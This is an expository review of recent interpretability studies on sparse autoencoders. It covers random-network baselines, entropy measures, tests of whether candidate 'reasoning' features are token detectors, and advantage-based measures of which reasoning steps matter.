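The failure isn't universal. Randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also sampled only 100 features per SAE, so they could have missed small differences.

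Why would a random network have features that are easy to describe? Text is sparse, in the sense that any passage contains only a few of all possible words. Write an activation as x = Dz, where z has only a few non-zero entries and D gives each entry a direction. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, much of the sparse structure seemed to survive them, and random networks may even add to it. In the noise control, the input vectors have no stable connection to words, so a description has nothing to capture.

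Paulo and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. With a random SAE on a trained network, median fuzzing accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.55, close to the 0.51 for random descriptions. So the scores depend on whether the SAE has learned anything.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in which each feature started with a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. These SAEs averaged 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. Korznikov and colleagues call this a critique of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

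However, their baseline is less random than it sounds. Adding 0.8 times a random unit vector to 0.6 times a perpendicular unit vector for a concept gives a direction that satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. In the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma model they used, a purely random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could also freely change which passages activate each feature. When they fixed that part at random instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

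### Accurate descriptions of simple features

One defense of the scores is that the descriptions of random networks may be correct. For example, one feature in the untrained network activates on the word "papers" in all of its top passages, and its description is about that word. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might "faithfully interpret" the simple computation a random network performs, and their paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

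This is a good defence of the scores as measures of prediction. The description is equally accurate whether the network learned to respond to "papers" or does so because of its random weights. But people usually study SAE features to find out what a network learned in training, and even if this reply is right, the scores don't measure that.

Some of the descriptions also make simple features sound more abstract than they are. In one randomised network, a feature's top passages mention Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and the feature activates on "Stark" each time. Llama described it as nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Another feature activates on "small" in all its top passages, but its description covers adjectives of size in general. Random inactive passages are a weak test of such a description, since few of them will have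 a size adjective marked.

To look for differences that the scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If a share pᵢ of the activation falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if features became more abstract. It was generally lower in the randomised networks and didn't rise in this way.

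The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. But the control's features were also hard to describe. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only the trained network had features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, meaning that they responded to many different tokens and a short description could still predict when they would respond. This is the study's best evidence that training produced something the average scores didn't reveal. The combination is still only a rough sign of abstraction, because a feature that responded to every punctuation mark would also score high on both. Heap and colleagues offer entropy as a proof of concept and don't claim that it measures abstraction directly.

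Labels supplied by people may measure what a network learned better than automatic descriptions do. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several measures on SAEs for image models. Measures that matched features to annotated concepts clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations, while other measures did not. The study randomised the SAE and its activations, so it doesn't show whether these measures would also separate trained networks from random ones.

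### Searching for reasoning features

A label such as "reasoning" is harder to check than a label for a feature that responds to "small". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that researchers would normally select as candidates for the "reasoning" label.

They compared written reasoning from two datasets, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions, with ordinary web text. For each feature, they recorded the highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. The 100 features with the largest d became the candidates. This is a condition label, and the two kinds of text differ in subject and style as well as in how much reasoning they contain.

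Ma and colleagues then tried to activate the candidates without any reasoning:

1. They found the tokens and short phrases that most strongly activated each feature in the reasoning text.
2. They inserted a few of these into web text. Sometimes they put three tokens at the start, scattered them or swapped them for existing words. At other times they inserted two-word or three-word phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them.
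3. They compared the feature's activation before and after, again using Cohen's d, and classified the feature by the strongest effect from any type of insertion.

An effect of at least 0.8 made a feature "token-driven", and an effect between 0.2 and 0.5 made it "weakly token-driven". Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven. In the 14 combinations that make up the main results, an average of 74% were at least weakly token-driven, but only 44% reached the 0.8 threshold. The lower figure is a safer estimate of how many candidates are word detectors, because an effect of 0.2 is a small shift, and a feature that shows it may still respond much more strongly to real reasoning than to a few stray words.

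For the remaining features, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected and write two kinds of counterexamples: texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of its top reasoning passages that should not. A text without reasoning counted if it reached half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

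None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of a textbook problem.

This result is strong evidence against taking the candidates' labels at face value, but weaker evidence that no reasoning features exist. Gemini could keep searching until it found failures, and it also made the final classification. When Gemini labels a paraphrase as containing the same reasoning, or a passage beginning "I need to figure out" as containing none, that label is also heuristic. It would help to add a positive control, in which researchers plant a feature that tracks some simple form of reasoning and check that the procedure does not reject it.

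### Can a word detector take part in reasoning?

Token insertion shows what activates a feature but not whether the network uses it, so a feature that responds to a word can still take part in reasoning. Suppose a feature is active whenever the model has just written "wait", and later layers use this signal to start rechecking the previous step. Inserting "wait" into a recipe would activate the feature, so it would count as token-driven. But removing the feature during a mathematics problem might stop the model from catching a mistake.

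The requirement that a feature survive paraphrasing is also strict. A network might handle reflection with several features, each for a different phrase, such as "wait" or "let me check". Each would fail the paraphrase test, even if together they covered the behaviour. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

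They also give a mathematical reason to expect that SAEs will favour the cues. Suppose a reasoning activation consists of a fixed cue of size 1 in one direction and a varied part, of total size about 1, spread at random over 100 other directions. In their simplified SAE, the sparsity penalty shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets any coordinate smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. The other coordinates are typically around 0.1, so nearly all become zero, and the varied part keeps about 1% of its squared size.

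The calculation assumes that the SAE has one feature for each of these directions. A real SAE might learn features that capture common combinations of directions, so Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their tests, not as a full account of training.

In their steering experiment, they amplified three candidate features, one at a time, while a Gemma model answered difficult questions. Accuracy on a science test fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. This doesn't show what the features normally do, because strongly amplifying almost any direction can disrupt a model. A more informative test would suppress a feature when it is naturally active and check whether the model then misses errors it would otherwise have corrected.

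### Judged and measured importance of reasoning steps

Researchers use keywords to label self-reflection and check those labels against judges. Both methods rely on the text of a reasoning step to indicate its role. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured part of that role directly, then tested whether a language model could recover it from the text.

They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Let V be the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from a given point. The advantage of a step is V just after the step minus V just before it. To estimate V, they had the model continue 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached the original answer.

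In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, which didn't change V. It later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and V rose from about 52% to 94% because the model had found a sign error. Du and colleagues regard the two steps as indistinguishable from the text alone. That seems a little too strong, since the second step says where the error might be, but few readers would guess that the steps' effects on V differed so much.

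Estimating V from fifty continuations is noisy. When V is near one half, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.10. Du and colleagues therefore assume that V stays constant over stretches of steps and use a statistical method to find where it jumps. They label a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that V changed by more than 0.1.

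By this standard, about 2% of steps were consequential in the main test data, which came from Qwen3 1.7B solving mathematics problems without its extended reasoning mode. Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate each step's importance. They also fine-tuned the same models on measured values from other problems.

They scored the ratings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the steps rated most important are consequential. Random ratings would score about 0.02. A perfect judge couldn't reach 1 because the labels are noisy, so they estimated a ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict labels derived from the other half. The best judge without fine-tuning scored about a ninth of the ceiling. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned judges.

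| Final answer | Random ratings | Fine-tuned judges | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | about 0.02 | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Correct | about 0.02 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The better results on wrong answers may partly reflect a surface cue. In those responses, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. If a model could still give either of two answers and then writes one down, V jumps even though the step contains no reasoning.

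Fine-tuning the largest judge gave about the same result as fine-tuning the smallest, which suggests that the text of correct solutions contains little usable information about importance. Much stronger models exist, though, and one might do better. Any judge that sees only the text is also limited, because advantage depends on the model that wrote it. A line that works out a difficult product may help a weak model but make no difference to one that would have got the product right anyway.

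Step-type labels carry some information on average. In correct responses from the model without extended reasoning, steps for managing uncertainty or checking earlier work were consequential more often than other types. A label such as "self-checking" might therefore help compare groups of steps, even though it is a poor guide to whether a particular check mattered.

Advantage doesn't capture everything people mean by importance, either. Suppose a model has to evaluate a long logical expression and can get it right from any point in its reasoning. V is then 1 throughout, and every step has an advantage of zero. Yet replacing one intermediate result with a false one might make the final answer wrong. Du and colleagues accept that such a step is logically necessary but defend the zero, because the step didn't change what the model was going to answer. A researcher who altered the step instead,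 as in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, might give it the opposite label.
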